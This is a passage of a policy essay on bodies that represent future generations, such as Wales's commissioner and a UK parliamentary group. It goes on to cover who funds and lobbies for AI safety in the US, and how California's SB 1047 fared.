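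The deputy has still had some success. In 2017 the court relied on a brief from him and his superior when it ruled that the state could not sell protected nature areas without legal guarantees that they would be preserved. A year later it struck down a law allowing people to drill wells without limit, after the president challenged it using the deputy's arguments. Both rulings rest on a clause in the 2011 constitution that requires everyone to preserve natural resources for future generations. Fülöp had pressed for the text to mention future generations, and his successors have used the wording even though he lost his office.

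The Welsh commissioner has a firm legal basis because of what happened to the UK's Sustainable Development Commission. That body had often criticised the British government's policies and had no law to protect it, and in 2010 the government decided to scrap it. Welsh politicians, who had supported a sustainability agenda across party lines, concluded that they needed legislation. Their 2015 Act requires public bodies, such as councils and health boards, to consider the long term and work towards seven goals for the well-being of Wales.

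### Do governments abolish the strong ones?

Jones and colleagues conclude from the cases of Israel and Hungary that politicians tend to reject an institution that gets too much power too early. They describe a dilemma in which an institution can be strong enough to protect future people or can last, but not both.

Rose tested this by scoring all 25 bodies out of 21 on their formal powers, their access to different stages of policy-making and branches of government, and the strength of their legal basis. The two highest-scoring bodies, in Hungary and Israel, no longer exist, and neither do the four lowest-scoring. Of the 19 in between, 16 survive.

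These numbers support the claim less than they first appear to. Suppose that governments had picked the nine bodies to close at random. Both of the strongest would have been among the nine about one time in eight, so their closure could easily be a coincidence. All four of the weakest would have been among them only about one time in a hundred. The evidence that weakness is dangerous is therefore better than the evidence that strength is. (One weak body, the Welsh Commissioner for Sustainable Futures, was only a stopgap until the present office opened, so its closure says little.)

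Both strong bodies also faced a change of government before they were abolished. Hungary's reform abolished the commissioners for civil rights, data protection and national minorities too, so Fidesz can't have been reacting only to the one for future generations. The claim fits Israel better, because members of the Knesset openly objected to the commission's authority, but one clear case doesn't establish a rule.

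A body's type may matter more to its survival than its strength does. Rose found that only four of the nine independent guardians, such as commissioners and ombudsmen, had survived, although two of the five that closed had successors. Eight of the ten stakeholder councils were still operating. These councils give seats to employers, unions, environmental groups and churches, which can complain if a government tries to close them. An independent commissioner represents people who aren't yet born and can't defend him, so he needs living allies, and he may lose them as he makes enemies.

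Belgium's Federal Council for Sustainable Development, founded in 1997, partly resolves the dilemma. It can't block government decisions, but the law requires the government to give reasons if it rejects the council's advice. The trade-off for the council's stability is that employers and unions, which have plenty of interests of their own, hold half of its 24 votes.

### Ten years of the Welsh Act

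The latest full review of the Welsh law is *Fit for the Future?* (2026), published in March by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The committee found good practice in some places but judged progress mixed and too slow. Few members of the public had heard of the Act. The committee also worried that there had been much more talk about the law than change people could see in their own communities.

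Much of the evidence was similar. The Auditor General for Wales said the Act was changing conversations and influencing long-term planning, but not driving the intended system-wide change. The commissioner, Derek Walker, said Wales was not on track to meet the seven goals, although public bodies were getting better at applying the law. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which officials use the Act's vocabulary while working in ways that undermine it. Mick Antoniw, a Labour committee member who had scrutinised the original bill, feared a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported.

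Several witnesses pointed out how hard it is to show that any decision resulted from the Act. Brexit, the pandemic and a rise in the cost of living also pulled officials' attention back to the present.

The committee heard repeated complaints that the law is hard to enforce. Nobody has used it to overturn a public body's decision, and attempts to use it against planning decisions on fast-food outlets failed. The legal scholar Caer Smyth told the committee that some of the law's duties looked enforceable in court. But these duties concern procedure, so a judge could check whether a council had considered the long term without judging whether its decision was good.

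The commissioner's strongest power is to formally review how a public body is meeting its duties. The office has used it only twice in ten years, both times under Howe. One obstacle is an accounting rule that stops the office from saving money one year to pay for a review the next. The office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends nearly £30 billion.

The committee wants the next government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. It also suggests that the Senedd, rather than the government, should appoint and fund the commissioner, since ministers now choose and pay the person who is supposed to hold them to account. Health bodies and some councils prefer the present approach. They fear that officials who now ask the commissioner for help would become defensive and do only what the law requires.

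If Jones and colleagues are right, a power to sue would endanger the Welsh office. Rose's figures give less reason to worry, and the office has a longer history and broader support than the Israeli one had. The more immediate danger is that it becomes irrelevant. Jenny Rathbone, who chaired the committee, said in the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026) that public bodies were "still reaching for short-term fixes", which the Act was meant to end.

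The new Senedd, elected in 2026, will have to decide. *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), published in July by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, said that a new government would set new well-being objectives. The committee wanted a rapid review of the Act by June 2027 and any changes in force before the next election, in 2030.

### The British parliamentary group

Jones and colleagues, who first published their study in 2018, advised Britain to begin with an all-party parliamentary group, which would be much weaker than a commissioner but needed only ten interested parliamentarians. The group could build support for a joint committee of both Houses, which would check every government bill for its effects on future people. The researchers wanted any new institution to cover catastrophic risks from technology, including artificial intelligence, as well as the environment. Cambridge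 students set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017.

*APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) describes the group as non-partisan support for parliamentarians who care about the future. The staff estimated that they spent 35% of their time on campaigns and 25% on research. They wrote speaking notes for MPs and worked with Lord Bird, the founder of *The Big Issue* magazine, on a bill to create a commissioner for the whole UK. Most people would call this work advocacy, and some of it lobbying, though the staff denied that the group was a lobby.

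*APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025), published in December 2025, is more critical. Weeatquince is the pseudonym of Sam Hilton, who did most of the group's work from March 2019 to early 2021. He and a colleague, Caroline Baylon, started with about £30,000. Membership rose from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021. In the 13 months to June 2021 the group spent £63,500, enough for fewer than two full-time staff. Its funders were the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good.

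Hilton failed to raise money for expansion and took another job. The group's junior employee resigned in 2022, which left Baylon to run it alone. In early 2024 she went to the United States to care for her family, and the group had no steady funding to hire a replacement. It lost its registration that March. It returned in November 2025, but although it had interviewed former ministers and heads of the civil service for its main inquiry, into long-term policy-making, it has never published the inquiry.

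The group depended on a few grants and one person, and the people it spoke for, who were not yet born, could not donate or volunteer. A group with paying members might have found someone else to keep it going.

The group's history also gives some support to the elite objection. Under Hilton, a former civil servant, the group concentrated on risk management and pandemics. Under Baylon, who had worked in defence and foresight, it turned to defence, Ukraine and scenario planning. Members' interests shaped the agenda too, but the needs of future people had hardly changed between the two periods. Hilton now thinks he should have warned the funders more clearly that a change of staff could change what their money paid for.

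### How the group scored itself

Hilton rates the importance of each policy change to the group's long-term goals as low, medium or high. He also gives each change two percentages, one for attribution (the group's share of the outside work behind the change) and one for the counterfactual (the chance that it would not have happened without the group).

| Policy change | Importance, 2021 and 2025 | Attribution, 2021 and 2025 | Counterfactual, 2021 and 2025 |
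|---|---|---|---|
| Government review of how it assesses risks | High, then medium | 85%, then 50% | 67%, then 67% |
| Scottish plan for a commissioner | Medium, then low | 95%, then 45% | 95%, then 95% |

(The 2025 scores for the first row also cover a House of Lords committee on risk, which the group says it helped to create.)

Campaigners who win easily should often be less sure that they caused the result. Before the group wrote its report on risk, the staff would have put the chance of a government review without their help at under 10%. The government then agreed so readily that they suspected it had been planning something similar, and they raised this chance to about a third, which is how they arrived at the 67%.

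The Scottish figures are harder to interpret. The attribution estimate fell by half because other organisations had kept up the pressure since 2021. The counterfactual estimate can stay at 95% if the group's early work was essential, but Scotland had still not created the post, so it is unclear what would have been different without the group.

All these figures are self-assessed. The staff wrote the 2021 scores partly for funders, and no independent evaluator has checked either set. Hilton's downgrades make him more believable, because he had little to gain from them. They also undermine the 2021 claim that the group was achieving one major policy win for roughly every £35,000. That year's report counted two wins, so if the Scottish plan no longer counts for much, the cost per win roughly doubles.

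Risk assessment does seem to have changed, though modestly. As the group had urged, the government's public register of national risks now covers the next five years for some dangers, instead of two. It still omits risks from AI, which the government discusses in other documents, and very unlikely disasters such as supervolcano eruptions. The rules on public spending have not changed to favour long-term resilience.

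Lord Bird's bill did less well. In January 2021, 66 MPs met young supporters of the bill during a week of campaigning, but the government had already said it could not support the bill as it stood. By that autumn, Brian and Hilton were suggesting that the group spend less effort on it. Hilton now thinks specific demands about particular risks might have achieved more than trying to make government think further ahead in general.

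### Promises in Scotland, at the UN and in the EU

The Scottish campaign progressed quickly at first. Philippa Whitford, an MP for the governing Scottish National Party, took up the idea after an event held by the parliamentary group, whose staff helped her draft a resolution. The party's conference passed it by a large majority in November 2020. The party then promised a law requiring public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. In 2021 a Green minister, Patrick Harvie, became responsible for appointing a commissioner.

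In the Scottish Government's 2023 consultation, people broadly supported a duty to think about the long term but were divided over whether Scotland needed a commissioner. A duty is easier to agree on because everyone can interpret it for themselves, while a commissioner would have a salary and the right to criticise. Sarah Boyack, a member of the Scottish Parliament, introduced her own bill. In December 2025 there was still no commissioner, and weeatquince thought Boyack's bill was unlikely to pass before the 2026 election.

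A lack of money has also delayed the appointment of a United Nations envoy for future generations. In 2013 a report by the UN Secretary-General suggested a High Commissioner for Future Generations, but member states never created the post. In September 2024 world leaders adopted a Declaration on Future Generations and "took note" of a proposal for a lesser post, a special envoy. Soon afterwards a senior official said the appointment would come within weeks, according to *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026). But in June 2025 the UN's budget committee declined to pay for it. The UN now describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of its finances and internal reforms.

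The declaration has had smaller effects. Jamaica and the Netherlands lead a group of countries pressing for its implementation, and the Secretary-General's office has been setting up a network of staff across UN agencies to encourage long-term thinking. The General Assembly will review progress in 2028. Diplomats can use that meeting to embarrass governments that have done nothing, but the declaration gives nobody the power to do more.

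The European Commission adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness on 4 March 2026. It already had a commissioner, Glenn Micallef, whose title includes intergenerational fairness. In the strategy, the Commission promises more long-term forecasting and an index to track inequality between generations. The strategy also makes the "Youth Check", which examines how major proposals would affect young people, part of the Commission's standard rules for drafting laws. A progress report is due in early 2028, in time for the UN review. Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar who also advises the Commission, contrasts the Commission's speed with the UN's delay.

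Much of the strategy concerns people who are already alive. Education, secure jobs, affordable housing and mental health care matter a lot to a 20-year-old, who can vote for them. Someone born in 2100 may benefit if these policies leave Europe richer or more stable, but may also have to pay off the debt if governments borrow to fund them. The Youth Check does not cover that person unless officials interpret "young people" very broadly.

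## Who pays for AI safety advocacy, and whom does it serve?

American campaigners for AI safety have found far richer donors than the British parliamentary group did. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that backs candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The group relies on large gifts rather than membership dues, and many of the donors who have identified themselves publicly work in AI. Raising $80 million from dues of $25 a year would have required 3.2 million members, nearly six times as many as the Sierra Club had around 1990.

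### The patrons

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of the movement's oldest funders. Its main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, describes the philanthropy's close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and used to run the philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

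American private foundations pay a penalty tax on money they spend on lobbying, so they tend to fund research, training and the general running costs of charities. Campaigns that want to lobby hard or take part in elections need other donors. Curi reports that by mid-October 2026, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on that year's races. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Guardrails Alliance, a newer group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and its 501(c)(4).

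Jacob Eliosoff runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community. He told Curi he started giving because he had watched the crypto industry use election money to influence candidates in 2024, and then saw Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by technology investors, prepare to do the same for AI. Other donors also said they cared less about a party or a particular policy than about stopping industry money from silencing candidates.

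Olson's theory allows for a few rich donors, but it does less to explain why Leading the Future's spending provoked them to give. Public First Action's organisers also credited a backlash against industry super PACs for their surge of donations in June. Donations made in reaction to an opponent could stop if that opponent retreats. Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million gift after his staff protested.

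### What Anthropic and its staff gave

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and announced a second gift of $20 million on 21 July (Anthropic, 2026), bringing its total to $40 million. News reports differ on the total because some predate the second gift. On 30 June, Axios quoted a person familiar with the matter who said the company had given nothing since February. In September, Scripps News attributed half of the $80 million to Anthropic.

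Scripps News seems to have compared what Anthropic had given by July with what Public First Action had raised by June. If the group had already raised $80 million before Anthropic's second gift, it had raised at least $100 million afterwards. Anthropic's share would therefore have risen from at most 25% to at most 40%.

Anthropic limited both gifts to public education and policy work, and barred Public First Action from using them to influence the election of any candidate. This restriction may matter less than it appears to, because money given for one purpose can free up money for another. If the group would have spent $40 million on education anyway, the gifts let it spend $40 million from other donors on elections instead. The restriction has more effect if the group would otherwise have spent much less on education.

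Anthropic staff have also given their own money directly to the network's super PACs, which can use it in elections. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in a project that tracks political spending, lists the individual gifts up to June 2026.

| Source | Amount | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in February and July | $40 million | Public education and policy, not candidate elections |
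| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | $1 million | Elections |
| Five other Anthropic employees | $2.15 million | Elections |
| Public First Action's transfers to its super PACs | About $8.5 million | Elections |

The transfers in the last row made up about two-thirds of the $12.9 million the three super PACs had reported raising. If the group kept to the restriction, the transfers can't have included Anthropic's corporate money, so they must have come from donors it has not named. When the transfers stood at about $5.5 million, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised the group for hiding its donors while demanding transparency from AI companies. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who had openly given $500,000, replied that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He is right about American campaigns in general, but Transformer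 noted that no other AI-focused 501(c)(4) was then passing money to super PACs.

By the end of June, Anthropic had given the group $20 million, and named donors had given the super PACs a little over $4 million. The rest of the group's money, at least $55 million, came from people or organisations the public cannot identify. Some of them may also work for AI companies, so the industry's share could be much larger than Anthropic's.

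*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenAI's executives among the donors who had given over $180 million to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups before the midterms. The report, by Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan group that wants tighter campaign finance rules, describes a common effort to elect candidates who would advance the donors' preferred policies. This fairly describes a small group of companies and rich people trying to shape the rules for their own industry, but it obscures how much those policies differ. Anthropic also could not legally give corporate money to the candidates.

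### What the companies spend on lobbyists

In their federal disclosures for July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a total of $5.79 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, instead gave a total of about $7.5 million, 61% more than in the same months of 2025.

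Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to accounting methods. Nvidia used a tax-code definition of lobbying, which includes some state lobbying and appeals to the public that are left out of the lobbying-law definition OpenAI and Anthropic used. This difference makes it hard to compare Nvidia with the others, but it doesn't explain why POGO's total is $1.7 million higher than the three reports combined. The lower figure is safer for the amount spent, though POGO's growth rate is still useful if it counted both years the same way.

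Anthropic's lobbying has grown especially fast. The company first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, it spent about 40 times as much. Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. By the end of the third quarter, their totals for the year had reached $5.64 million and $3.75 million. The older technology companies still spend more. Apple reported $3.1 million for the third quarter alone, and Google regularly exceeds $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

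Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". This is an exaggeration, since Anthropic also spends money on lobbying and has asked for binding rules. But its $5.64 million can't simply be counted as spending on safety, because in the third quarter it lobbied on children's online safety, chip exports and the electricity costs of data centres, among other subjects. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a disclosure lists the subject but not which provisions the company supported, and does not show that the lobbying worked.

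Public First Action's $80 million is more than twice the $37 million that POGO estimates the three companies spent on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to September 2026. This comparison overstates the advocates' resources relative to the industry's, because it leaves out the other big technology companies, the trade associations, and the $125 million that Leading the Future raised in the second half of 2025. Much of Public First Action's money also goes to advertisements rather than lobbyists. Individual safety groups can be tiny. Encode, which helped pass California's frontier AI law in 2025, had three full-time employees that year.

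### Advisers and evidence

Patrons can also help a cause by paying for expertise. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, trains people in technology policy and pays for them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. These fellowships attract people who could earn far more at an AI company, and host offices pay little or nothing for them.

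In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working for legislators who were writing AI rules, and described a network that gave one billionaire's philanthropy unusual influence. Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and chose the fellows itself. Later that year Politico reported that Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for other AI fellows in Congress, through a long-established scientific association. Fellows can affect policy without instructions from a donor. If a legislator has no other specialist, a fellow's own concerns will probably shape the agenda, whether they are about biological weapons or falling behind China.

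Civil-society groups also supply evidence to federal agencies in their public comments on proposed rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied what commenters cited. They collected 13,698 comments submitted to ten agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, all of which had led to some government response. They kept 2,664 after removing short comments, form letters and supplementary files. They then used a language model to extract the citations and checked the results against documents they had coded by hand.

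The table compares how often each type of organisation cited evidence with how often businesses did, for comments of the same length. A figure of 2 means twice as often. An asterisk marks a difference small enough, given the sample, to be due to chance.

| Evidence | Civil society | Trade associations and coalitions | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 2.55 | 1.73 | 1.52* |
| Research articles | 3.39 | 1.13* | 8.16 |
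| Government documents | 2.04 | 2.29 | 1.59* |
| Legal sources | 2.20 | 3.33 | 1.19* |

Civil-society groups made 2.32 times as many citations as businesses overall. They cited each type of evidence two to three times as often, except research articles, which they cited slightly more than three times as often (the paper also gives a figure of 3.47). Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information.

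Companies may not need to put their best evidence in a public comment, because they can present it in private meetings or leave the legal arguments to their trade associations. "Civil society" also covers many groups that have nothing to do with AI safety. And an agency may cite a comment without changing the rule. Tran and colleagues point to research on 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

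Civil-society groups also cited their own research. Of the 779 organisations and individuals in the self-citation analysis, 38 accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. Thirteen of the 38 were civil-society groups and ten were businesses. A safety group that cites its own report has a conflict of interest much like that of a company that cites research from its own laboratory.

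In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that companies can also use a demand for more evidence to delay rules, as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies did. They note that five of the 17 people who signed one prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not list. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as reporting duties. This is a good argument for the disclosure laws that safety groups have sought, but a weaker one for blocking a model, which would impose large costs before the evidence was available.

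### OpenAI's subpoenas

Nonprofits that depend on a few donors are easy to suspect of being fronts for them. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. The company was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, an estranged co-founder, and wanted to know whether he was funding or directing its critics.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home during dinner. OpenAI wanted his private communications with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. It also asked about the state's frontier AI bill, which Encode had supported but which was not part of Musk's lawsuit. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said he had received a similarly broad demand. He later said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

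Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's corporate restructuring, and Kwon said this raised reasonable questions about who was funding Encode. Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode's work. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the company's conduct.

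OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask about Musk's money. The requests for messages about a state bill are much harder to defend, because people may stop talking to a group if a company can later read what they wrote. Answering a subpoena is also a serious expense for a group with three employees, though a small one for OpenAI's opponents in court. It's hard to say whether OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics, but a less generous patron could easily have stopped supporting them to avoid the trouble.

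### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the story of the bootleggers and Baptists to AI. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI could destroy humanity, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and free software. He added that people who earn a salary for spreading alarm about AI are probably bootleggers too. As a warning, he cited the bank regulations that followed the 2008 crisis, which he thought had helped the biggest banks grow.

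David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026).

Supporters of frontier AI laws reply that revenue thresholds like the one in Illinois's SB 315 spare start-ups. Such a law would not protect the largest developers from a new start-up, but it could still help them compete with medium-sized ones. If compliance cost each covered developer $10 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.02%.

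Andreessen's accusation would apply more to licensing than to disclosure, because a company with a large policy team might get government approval sooner than a newcomer. Anthropic now wants governments to be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, so the accusation deserves more attention than it did when the company asked only for transparency.

Andreessen has financial interests of his own. NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying* notes that his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in OpenAI. He and his partner Ben Horowitz also each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). By his own reasoning, this would make him a bootlegger on the side of lighter regulation. His argument about incumbents may still be right, but financial interest cannot be a reason to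 dismiss only one side.

### Does a narrow donor base set the agenda?

A movement with a few large donors may neglect whatever those donors don't care about. Leicht, in *The Flood*, argues that a handful of advocacy organisations with similar tactical ideas dominate AI safety policy in Washington. He expects this concentration to grow as AI companies go public and their employees become rich, because new donors would find only a few groups ready to take their money, and those groups would have a strong incentive to discourage competitors. Leicht supports more spending on AI safety but thinks that concentrating it in so few groups could provoke a backlash against the whole cause.

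Some of this backlash has already come. Curi reports that allies of President Trump have started a campaign against Anthropic and safety advocates linked to effective altruism. A broader set of donors would make the advocates a less convenient target.

The movement's defenders can point out that its patrons do not all want the same thing. PauseAI wants to stop companies from training more powerful systems, while Anthropic trains them. Gage puts two new groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, in an "AI populist" faction separate from the older safety groups. Donors who mainly want candidates to feel free to speak may also leave those candidates more choice over policy than donors with a detailed bill in mind.

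But the new groups have widened the range of opinion more than that of donors. Technology workers back Guardrails Alliance, and Public First's disclosed donors include staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes both Public First and Leading the Future as promoters of AI that rely largely on tech money. The two networks disagree about how to regulate the industry, but neither wants it to stop. People who think advanced AI should not exist, or who have lost jobs to it, have far fewer donors to turn to.

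Donors' influence is hard to prove because a group may choose its aims before it finds someone to pay for them. A stronger test would be what the group does when a donor's interests change. If Anthropic opposed a safety bill, for example, and Public First Action then stopped supporting it, the group's agenda would look more like the company's than the public's. It would be good evidence of independence if the group kept supporting the bill and lost the company's money.

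### Do distant risks crowd out present harms?

Other critics say the movement spends its money and attention on speculative disasters while AI is already hurting people. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that AI safety has focused on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophic misuse, and has paid too little attention to workers. They cite research that found online job posts fell 21% for writing and coding after ChatGPT's release, and 17% for image creation after image generators arrived. They want governments to support displaced workers and pay people whose work companies use to train models. They also want a wider range of people involved in AI policy, partly to prevent regulatory capture.

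SB 315 shows why they worry. The bill could apply to a disaster that has never happened, but it would not help an illustrator who has lost her clients. Legislative time is limited, and a sponsor who devotes one session to catastrophic risk may not have another in which to work on copyright.

One good reply is that the same rules can serve both purposes. A duty to report incidents or protect whistleblowers may expose a danger to children as well as a risk of catastrophe, and Utah's HB 286 covered both. Another is that concern about one kind of risk may not reduce concern about another. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, some of whom read about existential risks from AI. Those who did became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

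These experiments measured ordinary people's concern, not how foundations divide their grants or how legislators divide their time, which are the resources Hazra and colleagues want shared differently. A donor who gives $1 million to a campaign against AI-assisted biological weapons cannot give the same $1 million to illustrators, but donors who became interested in AI because they feared extinction probably would not have given it to illustrators anyway.

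The movement's politicians have noticed the advantages of a broader message. When Public First Action announced that it had raised $80 million, its Republican co-founder, Chris Stewart, spoke about protecting children and American workers, and about protecting advanced technology from China, but did not mention extinction. This may bring the group closer to what voters want, but it makes it harder for donors and voters to know which of these aims the group would keep if it had to compromise.

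### Who elected the advocates?

Nobody elected Coefficient Giving or Anthropic to speak for the public. Union members can vote against their leaders, and paying supporters of the Sierra Club can stop paying, but the people AI safety groups claim to protect have no similar way to punish those groups for asking for the wrong law. Groups that depend on one patron instead of many members also have less reason to listen to anyone but that patron.

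Advocates can reply that nobody elected the trade associations either, and that elected legislators still decide what becomes law. Public First Action also told AFP that it has public opinion behind it. NBC's November 2026 exit poll gave this claim some support, since two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. But these voters have not necessarily endorsed annual audits or a particular auditor, and they may care more about jobs or electricity bills.

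The problem is more serious when an advocacy group tries to remove an elected official. Guardrails Alliance has opposed some Democrats, and others in the party have complained that this could help elect Republicans who are less likely to regulate AI. The campaign committee of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus defended Jimmy Gomez, one of the Democrats the Alliance opposed, saying he had already been fighting for AI safeguards. Both the committee and the Alliance's donors claimed to know what his constituents needed, but only the committee's members had to run for election.

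Groups could reduce this problem without recruiting millions of members. They could publish the names of their large donors, disclose when a donor works for an AI company, and record where they disagree with their donors. These steps wouldn't make the groups representative, but they would let legislators judge whose opinion they were hearing. Public First Action would have an especially strong reason to take them, because its first demand of AI companies is "Accountability and Transparency".

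### Telling capture from sincere support

A company can believe that AI is dangerous and also hope to profit from regulation, so we learn little by asking only about its motives. It is more useful to ask which rules it would support if it cared only about profit. A firm can profit from a rule that costs its rivals more, so support for a rule that costs the firm more than its rivals is better evidence of sincerity than any statement of principle.

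| Test | What a company seeking only profit would do | Anthropic's record |
|---|---|---|
| A law spares smaller rivals | Try to extend it to them | Supported SB 315, which mostly spares them |
| A bill protects all large developers from liability | Support it | Opposed SB 3444 |
| The government blocks one of the company's own models | Try to remove the power to block | Asked for such a power a month later |
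| A rule would restrict foreign competitors | Support it | Supports tighter export controls on chips |

The third test comes from June 2026, when the government stopped the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. That month, Dario Amodei also proposed that governments be able to stop the release of dangerous systems, and some of Anthropic's competitors objected that this would slow American companies in their race with China, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Anthropic repeated the demand in July, after the government had blocked its own launch.

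The record as a whole fits sincere concern better than a simple plan to shut out start-ups, but the company's conduct in each test also has a less flattering explanation. Anthropic may have risked little by opposing SB 3444 if it expected the bill to fail, and its opposition let it embarrass OpenAI. A law on blocking models might also be better for Anthropic than the system it faced in June, which Leicht describes as a licensing regime run by executive order, sometimes harsh and sometimes lax. A company that expects the government to interfere anyway may prefer fixed rules and a right of appeal.

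We can infer almost nothing about advocates' motives from their support for export controls, because such controls would appeal both to someone who feared that authoritarian governments might misuse AI and to someone who wanted weaker Chinese competitors.

Anthropic's existing safety work makes the test harder still. If a law required every developer to do what Anthropic already does, the company would pay almost nothing extra, while its rivals would have to hire staff and delay their products. Its large safety budget would look like a sacrifice even though it gave the company an advantage. The relevant figure is the law's additional cost to each company, which nobody outside the companies can calculate well. State regulators could begin collecting these figures when the first audits under SB 315 start in 2028.

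Private documents would also help show whom Anthropic's lobbying serves, because federal disclosures do not include the amendments a company requested. A company's public support for a bill means less if its lobbyists are privately asking for exemptions. The clearest evidence would be a draft in which Anthropic asked for a stricter duty that it did not yet meet, or for a looser one that only it needed.

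OpenAI employees have given money to safety groups opposing a super PAC that their own company's president helped to fund. Many of these donors probably own OpenAI shares, which could lose value if strict rules slowed the company down. A wish to protect an incumbent is therefore a poor explanation for their gifts. Anthropic's employees gave far more in the disclosed filings, but their employer agreed with them, so their gifts are weaker evidence of what they would sacrifice.

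## What have AI safety advocates won and lost in American legislatures?

By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models. Congress had passed no such law, but it had twice refused to stop the states from writing their own. AI safety groups campaigned for all three state laws, though each requires much less of developers than the bill those groups first took to California in 2024.

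### California tries twice

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. In California, the "sponsors" of a bill are the outside groups that propose and lobby for it. SB 1047 had three: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, Encode, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic group. The bill came to cover models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

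OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and so did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. They argued that it would slow innovation and discourage companies from publishing their models' weights, because a developer might be held responsible for how other people used them. Supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies.

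Anthropic asked for changes in a public letter that July. In August Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models, the threat of perjury charges for false safety statements, and much of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. This is unusually good evidence of a company's influence, because the request was public and Wiener said he had acted on it. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. The concessions did not win over the other large developers.

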